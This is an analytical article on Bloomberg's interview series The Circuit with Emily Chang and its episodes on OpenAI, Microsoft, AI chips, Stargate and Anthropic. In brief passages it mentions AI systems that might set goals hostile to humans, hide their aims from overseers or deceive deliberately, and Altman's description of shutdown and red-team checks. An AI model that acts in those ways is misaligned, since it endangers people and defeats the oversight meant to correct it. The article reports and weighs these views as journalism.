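# The Circuit with Emily Chang and its portraits of OpenAI and the AI race

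## What The Circuit is and how its episodes are made

*The Circuit with Emily Chang* is an American series of filmed interviews and location reports on technology, business, entertainment and culture. Bloomberg Media, the consumer news arm of the financial data company Bloomberg L.P., has made it since 2023. The journalist Emily Chang is its host and executive producer, and her guests include chief executives, film stars, athletes and politicians. About three in ten episodes focus on artificial intelligence. These run from June 2023, some months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, to June 2026, when Chang profiled OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

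The series is part of Bloomberg Originals, a streaming video brand. Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Originals Launches as New Brand for Exclusive, Premium Video Programming* (2023) announced a weekly show in which Chang would travel to meet founders and "influencers". It also promised companion podcasts and short clips for social media, so Bloomberg planned from the start to sell the same reporting in several formats. New episodes appear on Bloomberg Television, the Bloomberg Originals channel, Bloomberg's website and app, YouTube, and free or bundled streaming services such as Tubi and Samsung TV Plus.

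### Emily Chang's route to her guests

Chang came to Bloomberg in 2010 from CNN, where she had been a correspondent in Beijing and London. According to *Emily Chang*, an official biography from Bloomberg Philanthropies, she anchored the daily programme *Bloomberg Technology* for twelve years and also hosted *Studio 1.0*, a series of long interviews. The biography lists Apple's Tim Cook, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk among the executives she has interviewed. Chang brought those relationships to *The Circuit*, so a chief executive who agrees to appear generally knows her already.

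Her best-known work, *Brotopia* (2018), is less friendly to the industry. The book is about sexism in Silicon Valley and draws on more than two hundred interviews, most of which Chang conducted for it. Musk, who had attended one of the parties it describes, called the reporting "salacious nonsense". The software engineer Sean Welsh objected in a review that the book rested on anecdotes and offered no statistical or causal analysis. His objection may also apply to *The Circuit*, which relies mainly on what individuals say about themselves.

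Chang still does reporting that doesn't require her subjects' permission. Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Originals Series “The Circuit with Emily Chang” Returns for Season 4* (2025) mentions her Bloomberg News investigation into defects in Tesla car doors. Since 2024 she has also hosted a second Originals series, *Posthuman*, which Bloomberg Media's *Emily Chang* describes as being about what it means to be human in an age of AI.

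### Inside an episode

The 2025 episode on Stargate, the data centre project of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, shows how episodes are usually constructed. In Bloomberg's chapter list for the video, a two-minute introduction comes first, and then Chang tours the building site in Abilene, Texas. Next come a minute on the race between the big technology companies, a little over a minute on the vision of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and about as long on Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. The later chapters are longer, with four minutes on energy, nearly four on a Bloomberg reporter's reflections, four on risks, and just over six on how people in Abilene see the project. The chapter titles don't show who is talking, but they suggest that the episode is much more than a conversation with Altman.

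Most episodes begin with the location visit. In Abilene, it shows viewers the size of something usually reported only as a dollar figure. In other episodes, it is more of a backdrop. Chang learned to wakesurf with Zuckerberg at Lake Tahoe, went to a Formula 1 race with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and competed with Brian Chesky of Airbnb at baking cookies.

Narration connects the scenes and contains much of the producers' own reporting. In Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, the narrator reports that 70% of Americans think AI will kill jobs, and the film then turns to warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Narration gives the programme some independence from its guests because they cannot interrupt it, but they also have no chance to correct it.

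The editors build the episodes around a sit-down interview and break it up with news clips. In the same film, for example, Chang tells Amodei that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has accused him of confusing tasks with jobs. The editors cut to a clip of someone arguing that AI creates jobs, then return to the interview, where Chang adds the charge of "doom marketing" and Amodei answers. The clip gives the audience the opposing case in a few seconds, but the person in it never gets to respond to Amodei, so only Chang can challenge his answer.

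The show's outside voices vary widely. Chang interviewed Anja Manuel, an affiliate of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), about tariffs for the Stargate episode, according to CISAC's *Inside OpenAI's Stargate Megafactory with Sam Altman* (2025). In the Anthropic film, the outside voices are mostly news presenters and politicians in clips, and visitors to Anthropic's developer conference. Those visitors can describe how they use a product, but they are a poor sample of the people it affects.

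### One recording, several versions

Anyone quoting the series has to know which version a line comes from, because the Stargate material appeared in at least four forms within a few weeks. Bloomberg Media's *Emily Chang’s Emmy-Nominated Bloomberg Originals Series “The Circuit” Returns for Season 3* (2025) scheduled the online premiere for 20 May 2025 and the two-part television broadcast for 22 and 29 May. The podcast is dated 21 May and lasts 31 minutes, at least nine minutes less than the video. Bloomberg also released a separate, longer conversation with Altman, filmed at OpenAI's headquarters, which touches on humanoid robots and his life as a new father.

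The podcast version of an episode is sometimes longer than the television version. *The Circuit with Emily Chang*, an entry in a television database, lists the twelve episodes of the first season at 24 minutes each. The podcast of that season's OpenAI episode, from 2023, lasts 55 minutes, roughly twice as long.

By 2026 the extra material had moved to YouTube. The Anthropic film lasts about 47 minutes and aired on television in two half-hour slots. A week after the film, Bloomberg Originals (2026) posted an extended interview of more than 67 minutes with Dario Amodei alone. It has chapters on funding from big technology companies, a shortage of computing power and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help to build better AI systems), which the film covers briefly or not at all. The extra material also includes short clips, such as a ten-minute "bonus clip" of Zuckerberg on life and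 history.

Episode titles also change between versions. The podcast episode "Google CEO Sundar Pichai and the Future of Search" aired on television as "Sundar Pichai, Google, and the AI Boom", according to the listings in ZapTV's *The Circuit*.

### The AI episodes

The podcast feed is the most complete catalogue up to early 2026. My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes du podcast The Circuit with Emily Chang* lists 36 episodes and a trailer, which matches Apple's count of 37 items in Bloomberg's *The Circuit with Emily Chang* (2023). Ten of the 36 are AI episodes, if that means episodes whose main guests build, sell, finance or criticise AI systems or AI chips, and in which this work is the main subject or a large part of it. This excludes interviews in which AI is one topic among many, such as those with Chesky, Neal Mohan of YouTube and Governor Gavin Newsom of California. Two of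 the ten are debatable, because the Anduril episode is as much about weapons as about AI and the 2025 Microsoft episode is largely company history.

Season 5 added two more episodes in June 2026. The second, with the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, is mainly about gene editing but qualifies because of its title and Doudna's criticism of Silicon Valley's ideas about biology.

| Date | Episode | Main guests | Length |
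|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2023 | Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT | Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief; Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI backer | 55 min |
| 28 July 2023 | Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI | Ifeoma Ozoma, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble | 57 min |
| 18 August 2023 | Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs: Dawn of the AI Wars | Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sam Altman | 29 min |
| 9 May 2024 | Google CEO Sundar Pichai and the Future of Search | Sundar Pichai | 40 min |
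| 16 May 2024 | Anduril Founder Palmer Luckey Wants To Challenge the Masters of War | Palmer Luckey | 48 min |
| 23 July 2024 | The AI Era of Mark Zuckerberg | Mark Zuckerberg | 57 min |
| 6 December 2024 | AMD's CEO Wants To Chip Away at Nvidia's Lead | Lisa Su | 40 min |
| 21 May 2025 | Inside Stargate with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman | Sam Altman | 31 min |
| 6 June 2025 | Microsoft's Eras With Bill Gates, Steve Ballmer and Satya Nadella | The three Microsoft chiefs | 54 min |
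| 27 June 2025 | Marc Benioff's Race to One Billion Agents | Marc Benioff (Salesforce) | 31 min |
| 10 June 2026 | Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut | Dario and Daniela Amodei | 47 min |
| 24 June 2026 | Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet | Jennifer Doudna | 24 min |

Dates and lengths for episodes through 2025 come from the podcast, which can appear a day or so after the video. Those for the two 2026 episodes come from the video.

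A few technical terms recur in nearly all of these conversations. *Compute* is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It matters so much because, over the past decade, developers found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, improve fairly predictably with more data and compute. An *AI chip* is a processor suited to the parallel arithmetic of AI, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), and a data centre like the one in Abilene houses very large numbers of them. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary and guests do not always say which one they mean. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. According to the Anthropic film, hallucinations occur because models learn to predict the next word and sometimes invent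 something when they lack the information. The film treats deliberate deception by a model as a separate problem.

### Sponsor and audience

Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Originals Series The Circuit with Emily Chang Returns for Season 5* (2026) announced the fifth season on 3 June 2026. The season opened with Anne Wojcicki of the genetics company 23andMe. The other announced guests were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Boris Cherny (who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code), Jennifer Doudna, and the model and entrepreneur Karlie Kloss. AT&T Business sponsored the season, as it had the previous two.

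The announcement also gives an audience of 53.5 million viewers for April 2026, but that number covers all of Bloomberg's digital video and streaming, and *The Circuit* was not releasing new episodes that month. Bloomberg's earlier company-wide figures were a monthly average of 30 million for 2023 and 62 million for 2024. For 2025, Bloomberg Media's *“The Circuit with Emily Chang” Returns with a Special Episode* reported an average of more than 55 million and emphasized a 25% rise in hours watched. Bloomberg may have changed how it counts viewers, so the apparent fall since 2024 is weak evidence that the audience shrank.

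The best public evidence of the series' own audience is the view count on each YouTube video. The Stargate episode had about 3.5 million views by September 2025, while the separate Altman interview had about 236,000. The season 5 opener with Wojcicki had 430,000 in July 2026, a few weeks after release. These counts leave out television, Bloomberg's own site and the podcast, and one person can account for several views. Still, the audience appears to depend heavily on the subject, and far more people seem to watch the edited film than the long interview behind it. The Stargate episode also earned an Emmy nomination for science and technology coverage in April 2026, but it was not among the winners that Bloomberg listed in June.

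### The argument over access

Access journalism is reporting that depends on the cooperation of the people it covers. One objection to it is that a guest who dislikes the result can refuse the next invitation, and so can other executives who watched. Bloomberg has a commercial interest in guests accepting, because it advertises each season with the names of past guests and its publicity regularly uses the words "exclusive" and "intimate". Altman and Nadella have each appeared twice. This dependence matters even if nobody softens a question on purpose, because it determines who gets airtime.

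In ten of the twelve AI episodes, the main guests run, founded or financed companies that sell AI or the hardware for it. Critics of the industry were the main guests once, in July 2023. The closest to a critic since then has been Doudna, a co-founder of a biotechnology company.

The case for access is that leaders won't answer on camera without it. Only Altman can explain his reasons, and a filmed answer is hard to disown when events turn out differently. An interviewer with access can also still challenge her subject. In the Anthropic film, Chang raised a reported American missile strike on a girls' school in Iran and asked whether Anthropic's model Claude had played a part. When Amodei stressed that a human makes the final decision, she pointed out that the school had a website and that a Google search would have found it. No outside critic could have put that to him in person. Amodei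 said he did not know what role Claude had, and Chang could not press further because she had no document to check his answer against.

An interview is close to the only source on a leader's motives, plans and what they are prepared to say in public. It is less useful on how a product affects jobs, electricity supply or security, because the head of the company has a large stake in the answer. On those subjects, an hour with that person is worth less than a few days with independent data. The series is at its best when Chang brings her own reporting to the interview, and weaker when she has only a question. For example, she put it to the Amodeis that holding back Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, was just good marketing. The answer was that Anthropic had "suffered enormously commercially". The film gives no figure for the loss, and Chang's next question is about something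 else.

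## The 2023 episodes on OpenAI, Microsoft and their critics

Chang first interviewed OpenAI's leaders over a few months in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous but the company's internal conflicts were still private. The podcast versions came out between June and August. On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer Chang had profiled in June, interim chief executive. Altman returned within five days. The events of that week, and sworn testimony from 2026, are relevant to much of what Altman, Murati and their partners had told Chang about safety and control.

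### The decision to release ChatGPT

In The Circuit's *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT* (2023), Chang asked Murati about the day OpenAI decided to release its chatbot. Murati described a more gradual process. Staff and a few trusted users had been trying ChatGPT for a while, outside experts had looked for weak points, and the company thought it would learn more from a larger group. "We definitely wanted people to try to break it," she said. The project had begun as research into the truthfulness of language models, and OpenAI had not set out to dominate search.

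The argument for early release is that a laboratory can't predict every use of such a general tool, so it should release the tool while mistakes still do little harm and fix problems as they appear. But those mistakes harm people outside the company, who were never asked. Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who studies racism in search engines, made this complaint about the whole industry in The Circuit's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023). She said companies launch products and no one checks for damage until researchers, community organisers and journalists expose it.

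OpenAI did have a board to oversee it. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter after the fact, according to PYMNTS. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Murati had mentioned trusted users and outside experts but not the board. Chang didn't ask about the board, though she had little reason to at the time.

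In the video version, Chang asked Murati whether anyone had left OpenAI because they disagreed. Murati said that some people had left to start other organisations over "disagreements on the strategy around deployment", meaning how and when to release models. She named nobody, but she probably meant the founders of Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who gave Chang his own account in 2026. The exchange is missing from the transcript of the longer podcast, but two transcripts of the video, *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT* (2025) and GoTranscript's *Inside OpenAI*, have the same wording.

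### Errors, jobs and the Kenyan contractors

Hallucination was among Murati's biggest worries. Chang asked why ChatGPT couldn't sometimes admit that it didn't know. Murati answered that the goal in training is "not to predict the next word reliably or safely". She said OpenAI had spent more than six months making GPT-4 more accurate and safer before releasing it, and was testing a feature that let ChatGPT consult the web.

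She also defended the word "hallucination", because people make up answers too, sometimes without meaning to. The comparison explains the term but doesn't help the user much. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former policy manager at Pinterest, pointed out in the whistleblowers episode that a chatbot could present a bad answer as the only answer, with no sources for the reader to check.

Murati said there were "definitely going to be jobs that will be lost", while others would change and new ones would appear that nobody could yet imagine. Her example of a new job was the prompt engineer, a specialist in wording requests to AI systems. She gave no estimate of how many jobs would go. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and early OpenAI backer who also appears in the episode, expected AI to create many more jobs than it eliminated, though he recalled how much people had suffered in the cities during industrialisation.

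Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, argued that an artist can lose work to an image generator that is worse than the artist if the client thinks the result is good enough. The flood of synthetic images would also create more jobs in content moderation, which is grim work. Hoffman's forecast could therefore be right about the total number of jobs even if many people ended up with worse work than before.

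Chang raised a report that contractors in Kenya had earned about $2 an hour to read and label disturbing text to make ChatGPT less toxic. Murati replied that OpenAI had chosen the contractor for its "known safety standards", had since stopped working with it, and shared mental health standards with its contractors. She acknowledged that the work was difficult but did not dispute or defend the pay.

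Chang later read this answer to the critics. Gebru called the use of an outside contractor a known tactic for avoiding accountability, and Noble said the technology industry had borrowed it from fashion. Gebru had also heard from a worker who labelled output for OpenAI's models. He described symptoms of post-traumatic stress and said they were worse with generated material, because he went home wondering whether people really did such things. The subject does not come up in the August episode, for which Chang interviewed Altman.

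### How worried the executives were

Murati told Chang that extinction was a real possibility because AI systems able to set their own goals might decide that those goals conflicted with ours and that they gained nothing from having people around. She didn't think recent events had raised or lowered this risk. She considered present risks highly probable, and said that if developers could not handle those "while the stakes are low", they had little hope of handling harder ones.

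That last argument is in the podcast but not in the video, where her answer ends soon after she says the risk has been "quite hyped". Television viewers therefore heard her play down the risk of extinction without hearing why she would start with smaller problems. Her explanation is reasonable as long as later dangers resemble earlier ones. It works less well for a system that hides its aims, because practice with chatbots that make obvious mistakes may not prepare anyone to detect hidden aims.

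Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Murati agreed with much of what the letter said about risk and named acceleration as a danger. But she doubted that a letter could make anything safe or that every country would obey it. When Chang suggested that the train had left the station and we should stay on it, Murati said, "That's one way to put it for now." She favoured having some trusted authority audit AI systems.

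Hoffman was much less worried. He complained that discussion of AI was "too much of the fear based versus hope based", when existing models already made it possible to put a tutor or a doctor on every smartphone. He had told Musk to stop saying "robocalypse" because he considered the chance of one negligible compared with everything else. His evidence was that larger language models had proved easier to align with human interests. He thought machines smarter than humans were more likely to arrive after our lifetimes than during them, and that starting to regulate now would be "broadly dangerous and destructive".

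Hoffman is right that delay can do harm, especially to people who have no doctor. But whether the debate is too fearful depends on how likely the bad outcomes are, and one trend in the models of 2023 is weak evidence that the risk of the worst outcomes is negligible. He also had a stake in AI, since he sat on Microsoft's board and was looking for AI companies to invest in, although he said that the money he made now was going to his foundation.

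Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar case in The Circuit's *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023). The podcast is dated August, but he and Chang discuss the launch of GPT-4 and the collapse of three banks as fresh news, so they probably spoke in the spring. Nadella said people already lived with AI on "autopilot", meaning recommendation systems that steer their attention by rules they can't see. He called a chatbot a "copilot" because it waits for a request and produces a draft, which the user checks as if "inspecting somebody's homework".

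This gives control to the person typing, if they have the time and knowledge to check, but it doesn't help someone whose mortgage application they are assessing. Nadella had also told Chang, approvingly, that chat-based search was "very habit forming", which makes it sound similar to the products he was criticising.

Chang asked Nadella about reports that Microsoft had laid off a team working on ethical and responsible AI. He said that restructuring weighed on him heavily, but that this work was "no longer a side thing" and belonged in every product, like quality or design. The drawback of this approach is losing a separate team that can object to a launch without working for the people who want to launch. Gebru saw the cuts to ethics teams at Microsoft, Google and Twitch as part of a backlash against employees who spoke up. Nadella also said that neither AGI nor a runaway AI was close, and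 that "we overstate the risk".

Altman had publicly taken the opposite position in May 2023, when he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives and researchers backed it, according to Government Technology's *Sam Altman Calls AI ‘Most Important Step Yet’ for Humans, Tech*. The statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

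Chang met Altman backstage at Bloomberg's technology summit in San Francisco in June 2023, after his long tour of meetings with world leaders. She asked whether his bunker was ready, and he said a bunker "will not help anyone if there's an AI apocalypse". He called the "kill switch" a joke. OpenAI could shut down its data centres, he said, but in practice the switch consisted of safety tests, outside audits and red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws. He expected upsides "far greater than anything we have seen" but called the potential downside "super bad". He said the chance of a good future was "very high", but would not put a number on it and made fun of people who argue over exact odds.

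Someone can consistently think success is very likely and sign the extinction statement, because even a 1% risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of around 80 million lives. Altman made roughly this argument on stage at the same summit, where he said that even a small chance of a future GPT-9 being really bad "deserves attention". But someone who puts the risk at 1% would probably disagree with someone who puts it at 20% about whether to pause, even though both could call the chance of a good future high.

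The public also has to take his description of the kill switch on trust, because it cannot see the procedures involved. Toner later alleged that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes several times. Bret Taylor, the company's chair, replied through PYMNTS that an independent review had found that Altman was not dismissed over concerns about product safety. Both could be true, since directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them without thinking that a particular product is dangerous.

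### Harms that had already happened

Gebru, Noble and Ozoma talked with Chang at Ozoma's farm in Santa Fe. Gebru had criticised the technology behind ChatGPT long before its release. Google forced her out in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models (MIT Technology Review, 2020), though Google says she resigned. Ozoma persuaded Pinterest to stop promoting former slave plantations as wedding venues. The press praised the company, but she says her manager then marked her down for bias. She later helped pass a California law that limits the use of non-disclosure agreements to silence workers.

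The harms they described to The Circuit mostly involved ordinary software. Algorithms influence who gets a mortgage, what care a Black patient with kidney disease receives and how long a court sends someone to prison. Police arrest people after a face recognition system matches them to the wrong photograph. Universities use software to predict which applicants will graduate on time, and Noble, who worked thirty hours a week as a student, said it would not have picked her.

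These harms can occur without a machine that has goals of its own, because the software may be doing what a bank or a police force bought it to do. The victims are particular people, often poor or Black, and researchers can document what happened to them, whereas the case for extinction risk rests on forecasts about systems that did not yet exist. The remedies also differ. The three women wanted civil rights law for the digital age, liability for faulty products, compensation, and protection for employees who speak out.

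Altman's proposal shows how far apart the two agendas were. On stage in June, he called for certification, audits and safety tests for models above a very high capability threshold. He wanted only light regulation for everything below it, which would include mortgage algorithms, since they fall far short of the threshold.

Gebru called the pause letter "completely unhinged" because it treated AI as magical and drew attention away from people who were already losing opportunities. Noble suspected that the signatories wanted to slow their rivals and catch up, and Gebru noted that Musk had announced his own chatbot soon after signing. The suspicion is reasonable for Musk but hardly explains the academics who signed. The warning could also be true even if the motive was bad, and the guests gave more reasons to put present harms first than to think future ones impossible.

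Chang suggested that Altman, Nadella and Hoffman claimed to care about the same issues, but Noble disagreed. She thought some kinds of AI should not be on the market at all, and she said the companies had adopted their critics' language and then "put themselves in charge of solving the very problems". Ozoma told Chang that journalists were also to blame, because they rushed to cover each new product with the companies' talking points. The guests largely agreed with one another, and the companies' side came only in statements from Pinterest and Google that Chang read at the end, so the episode would have been stronger with named cases and figures.

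### "The board can fire me"

Altman made his best-known remark from the June summit in the separate interview on stage, which Robison (2023) dates to 22 June, not in the podcast episode. Chang asked why people should trust him with so much power. According to Analytics India Magazine, he replied, "You shouldn't," and added that the board should in time become democratic enough to include all of humanity. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* quotes his reasons: he had no shares with extra votes, and "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

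Five months later the board fired Altman, saying that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with directors, Fortune (2023) reported. During the crisis Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. "Sam this is very bad," she replied. Fortune (2026) quoted the exchange from evidence in a later trial. The board soon announced Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, as Altman's replacement, according to Quartz.

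More than 700 employees then threatened to resign unless Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came back. Murati's name was first on their letter. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal and now regretted it, also signed near the top. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) also reports that Microsoft offered Altman a job and promised to match the pay of anyone who followed him.

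Altman told Bloomberg's Brad Stone two months later that the board "did have all of the power there". The board could dismiss him, as he had told Chang, but it could not make the dismissal last once the staff were ready to leave. He took the staff's letter threatening to resign as proof of their commitment to the mission, because resigning would have destroyed the value of their shares. Microsoft's offer reduced what they stood to lose, so the letter is weaker proof than he suggested.

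The week also complicates an answer Hoffman gave in June, when Chang asked him about Musk's charge that Microsoft effectively controlled OpenAI. Hoffman said that the nonprofit controlled the business "in every way that really matters". Although the nonprofit had the votes in November, Microsoft could offer the staff jobs.

Murati gave her own view of Altman under oath after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. In recorded testimony played in court in May 2026, she said Altman had been "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and had undermined her as technology chief. Yet she had wanted him to stay, and in 2023 had pressed the board for a fuller justification because the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", The Standard reported. Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying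 to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Chang interviewed Murati again that June, at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. Murati was by then running an OpenAI competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) called the interview her first major public appearance in 18 months. In Bloomberg Live's *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), she said the crisis had seemed to happen overnight, but for her it followed years of thinking about OpenAI's mission and governance. Some of that thinking must have predated the 2023 profile, in which she said only that disagreements called for "constant dialogue" and a way to "systematize these concerns".

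Fortune (2024) noted that Murati had denied a report that she complained to the board about Altman before his dismissal. She now said that the board had asked her for feedback and that she had given it and stood by it. The two accounts are consistent if the directors approached her. She regretted not looking harder at the transition plan when she agreed to take over, because there wasn't one. She thought OpenAI would quite likely have "imploded" without her later intervention.

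When Chang asked whether people should trust Altman, Murati did not say yes or no. She said decisions "should not hinge on one person" because even well-intentioned people misjudge consequences, and she called for checks and balances, transparency and wider access to knowledge and tools. Altman had said much the same on Bloomberg's stage three years earlier. Murati's answer did not address who should be able to remove the head of an AI company, or how that decision could be upheld if the staff threatened to walk out.

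## The race for chips and data centres, 2024 to 2025

In 2023 Chang had mostly asked AI's leaders whether the public could trust them. Over the next two years she asked more about how they competed with one another, and by 2025 about where they would find enough chips, electricity and money.

### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Sundar Pichai spoke to Chang in May 2024, shortly before Google's annual developer conference. Bloomberg lists the future of search and Google's faster work on AI models among the subjects. These are closely linked because Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives people less reason to click on anything. Google could hurt its own business if it moved quickly, but it could lose users to ChatGPT if it didn't. One advantage it had over OpenAI was that it already designed its own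 AI chips and ran its own data centres.

The Zuckerberg podcast came out on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released its language model Llama 3.1. Anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and run it on their own machines. OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their best models secret. Open release lets outsiders study and adapt a model without asking Meta, but Meta can't withdraw a copy that someone misuses. Meta could afford open release better than OpenAI could, because it makes its money from advertising and doesn't need to charge for access to a model.

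The June 2025 episode with Bill Gates, Steve Ballmer and Satya Nadella came in Microsoft's fiftieth year, at an awkward point in its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI had relied on Microsoft for data centres, but in January 2025 the companies revised their contract to let OpenAI buy computing elsewhere, provided Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. Marc Benioff of Salesforce, also a guest of Chang's that June, had already declared the "honeymoon" over, according to Ghaffary, Ford and Chang's *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (2025), which Chang co-wrote for Bloomberg Businessweek alongside her Stargate episode.

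### Lisa Su's challenge to Nvidia

Most companies in this race bought their AI chips from Nvidia. AMD, run by Lisa Su, also makes GPUs and has been trying to catch up. Chang met Su in late 2024, ten years after she became chief executive, to discuss her career, the risks she has taken to compete with Intel and Nvidia, and her long-term view of China. Chang also met Toto Wolff and Lewis Hamilton of the Mercedes team at the Formula 1 race in Austin, Texas, and looked at the AMD technology in the team's cars.

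AMD's difficulty involves software as well as hardware. Developers have spent years writing AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a customer who switches to AMD has to adapt that software. A small customer may decide against this work, so AMD needed a very large one that would benefit enough from a second supplier. American export controls also restrict which AI chips AMD and Nvidia can sell in China, so a US government decision can close much of a large market to both companies. Chang discussed chip sales to China again in 2026, with Dario Amodei.

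Su got her large customer in October 2025, ten months after the episode, when she and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a partnership worth tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI would install hundreds of thousands of AMD chips at Stargate sites, as Goldman reported in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (2025). The deal also lets OpenAI eventually own about 10% of AMD's stock, according to Heath (2025).

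If the partnership raises AMD's share price, OpenAI's stake gains value and in effect pays for some of the chips. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because their share of the company shrinks. Brockman expected more "creative" deals with suppliers. Such deals make it harder for outsiders to judge how strong demand is, since a chipmaker that helps its customer pay may be selling chips the customer could not otherwise afford.

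### Who pays for Abilene, builds it and uses it

Chang's Stargate episode came out on 20 May 2025 and runs about 42 minutes. Four months earlier, Altman, Masayoshi Son and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, had stood beside President Trump at the White House and promised up to $500 billion for AI infrastructure. A person familiar with the planning told Ghaffary and colleagues that the event came together within days.

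In May, Stargate LLC, the company behind the promise, still had no board or chief executive. According to another unnamed source, OpenAI and SoftBank had each agreed to put in $19 billion, and Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX $7 billion each. That comes to $52 billion, about a tenth of the promised $500 billion. "We don't need $500 billion in one day," said Son, who planned to finance each site separately with a mix of equity and debt.

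Crusoe, a startup that develops data centres, is building the Abilene site and expected to spend about $12 billion on it, not counting the chips. Primary Digital Infrastructure helps arrange the financing, which includes loans from JPMorgan Chase, and the energy company Lancium develops the electrical system. Oracle leases the buildings and fills them with servers for OpenAI, which therefore doesn't have to buy the buildings or the chips. The lenders depend on rent from Oracle, which in turn depends on OpenAI being able to keep paying.

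The chapter on Crusoe's founding runs for more than four minutes, about three times as long as the chapter on Son, according to Bloomberg's chapter times. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, had never built anything so large and told Businessweek, "I've had to learn a lot on the job." His partners were not much more experienced. Oracle had 3% of the cloud market, and SoftBank's investment funds had lost heavily on the office company WeWork. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the only companies that had built cloud infrastructure on this scale, were not investing in Stargate. Son admitted that he sometimes got "crazily overexcited" but said his mistakes had made him stronger.

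Amodei called Stargate "chaotic", and Elon Musk called it "fake". Both ran competitors of OpenAI. Musk also knew something about the site, because Oracle had discussed it with him before Altman got involved. Altman's response to Musk's claim was "He says all sorts of crazy stuff", which doesn't explain where the money would come from.

### Why OpenAI wanted more compute

Peter Hoeschele, an OpenAI vice president, traced Stargate to a research paper that Amodei and others wrote while at OpenAI about the *scaling laws* that link a model's abilities to data and compute. Altman put more emphasis on customers, telling Chang that OpenAI used to think mainly about training and had not considered "how much people were going to use these models", as quoted in People Matters' *‘It’s coming’*. Generating each answer or picture, which engineers call *inference*, also takes computing power, and the total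 grows with the number of users.

Altman's example, which the episode spends almost three minutes on, was a craze in spring 2025 for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. "We had to borrow compute capacity from research," he said, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Says AI and Humanoid Robots Will Soon Change Jobs Forever*. The shortage was therefore serious enough to slow OpenAI's other work. But the craze is weak evidence that users will pay enough to cover the cost of a data centre.

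A few months earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that seemed to need much less compute. This raised a harder objection, because the world may need fewer data centres if models keep getting more efficient. Altman answered, as DataFunTalk paraphrases him in *Sam Altman Reveals the ‘Stargate’ AI Infrastructure Blueprint and Its $500B Future*, that if the cost of AI fell to a tenth, people might use twenty times as much. With twenty times the use and a tenth of the compute for each use, OpenAI would need twice its present capacity.

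Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Chang raised it by name, and Altman said it was simply how technology works. But it doesn't always happen, because it depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Altman's twentyfold increase in use was an illustration, and if use grew only fivefold in his example, OpenAI would need half as much compute as before.

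Later events have mostly supported Altman's view of demand, though cartoon pictures were not what drove it. In June 2026 he told CNBC (2026) that coding models were the biggest driver.

### Energy, risks and the people of Abilene

The Abilene data centre has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, enough to power hundreds of thousands of homes. New connections to the grid can take years, so Crusoe bought gas turbines and had a power plant built on the site to supplement the local supply. People in Abilene had reason to worry about the grid, because the Texas blackouts of 2021 led to six deaths in the county. Water was less of a problem, since the cooling system recycles most of it.

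The episode's longest chapter covers local views. Ghaffary and colleagues report that Mayor Weldon Hurt expected new workers to bring business to restaurants and homebuilders. Crusoe promised 357 permanent jobs, or one for every $34 million of its construction costs. That is slightly more jobs than an average Walmart Supercenter provides. In return, the city and county gave Crusoe large tax breaks.

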